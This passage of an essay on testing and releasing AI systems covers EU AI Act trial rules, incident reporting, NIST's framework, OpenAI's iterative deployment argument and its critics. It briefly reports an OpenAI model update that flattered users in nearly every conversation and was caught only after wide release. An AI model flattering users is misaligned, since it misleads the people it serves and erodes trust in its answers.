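The EU AI Act has the closest thing to a trial regime for AI. It allows companies to test certain high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, on real people before putting them on the market. A regulator must approve the plan, and the test can last six months, with one possible six-month extension. Participants must normally give informed consent and can leave at any time, the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, and people who are vulnerable because of age or disability must have appropriate protection.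 These conditions suit a supervised group, but they don't produce a random sample, because participants who consent are volunteers.

After release, the provider of a high-risk system in the EU will have to collect data on its performance throughout its life and report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside the high-risk category. Developers of the most capable models have separate duties to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, but they do not have to show that their first users resemble later ones.

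In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It recommends that evaluations involving people protect the participants and represent the relevant population, and that developers test systems in conditions like those of actual use and keep monitoring them after release. This is sensible advice, but NIST leaves each company to decide which population is relevant and how many people are enough. Neither the Act nor the framework sets a minimum number of people from any high-risk group.

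### Learning by releasing

OpenAI defends releasing successive models to the public as "iterative deployment". It argues that no laboratory can predict what millions of people will do with a new system. In its view, frequent, modest releases let the company learn while the stakes are low and give everyone else time to adapt, whereas keeping a system private until it is very powerful would mean discovering its faults all at once.

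Wide release can reveal problems that earlier testing missed. OpenAI caught the sycophancy problem within days of wide release, although the update had got through every earlier check. Users made up questions for AI Overviews that no tester had thought of. Delaying wider access also harms people, such as patients who go without a drug that works while its maker runs another trial.

Critics reply that releasing a product teaches its maker only about harms that someone reports. OpenAI noticed flattery quickly because it appeared in nearly every conversation, but it did not publish estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis until almost three years after ChatGPT's launch. Each model may also be only a little better than the last, but it can reach hundreds of millions of people within days, so exposure is hardly gradual. And the people whose experiences companies learn from have usually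 not agreed to this.

Medicine has similar arguments about speed. Abaluck and colleagues cite research finding that about a third of the new therapies the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 were later withdrawn or received a serious safety warning or official safety notice. Supporters of early release can cite this as evidence that monitoring worked, while critics can argue that patients were harmed by problems the trials missed. The same paper cites studies finding that drugs approved after shorter FDA reviews had worse safety records, and others arguing that the agency sacrifices too much speed for safety.

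I find the case for learning by release convincing when a harm is common, visible and reversible. It is weak for harms that are slow, private or permanent, which supervised groups and long comparisons are designed to find. It also gives no reason for a company to skip those stages, since the company can learn from them too.

A wide release can also make a product hard to withdraw. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this dilemma in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, too many of them depend on it to change it easily. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users who had grown attached to the older model protested, and within days the company gave paying customers access to it again.
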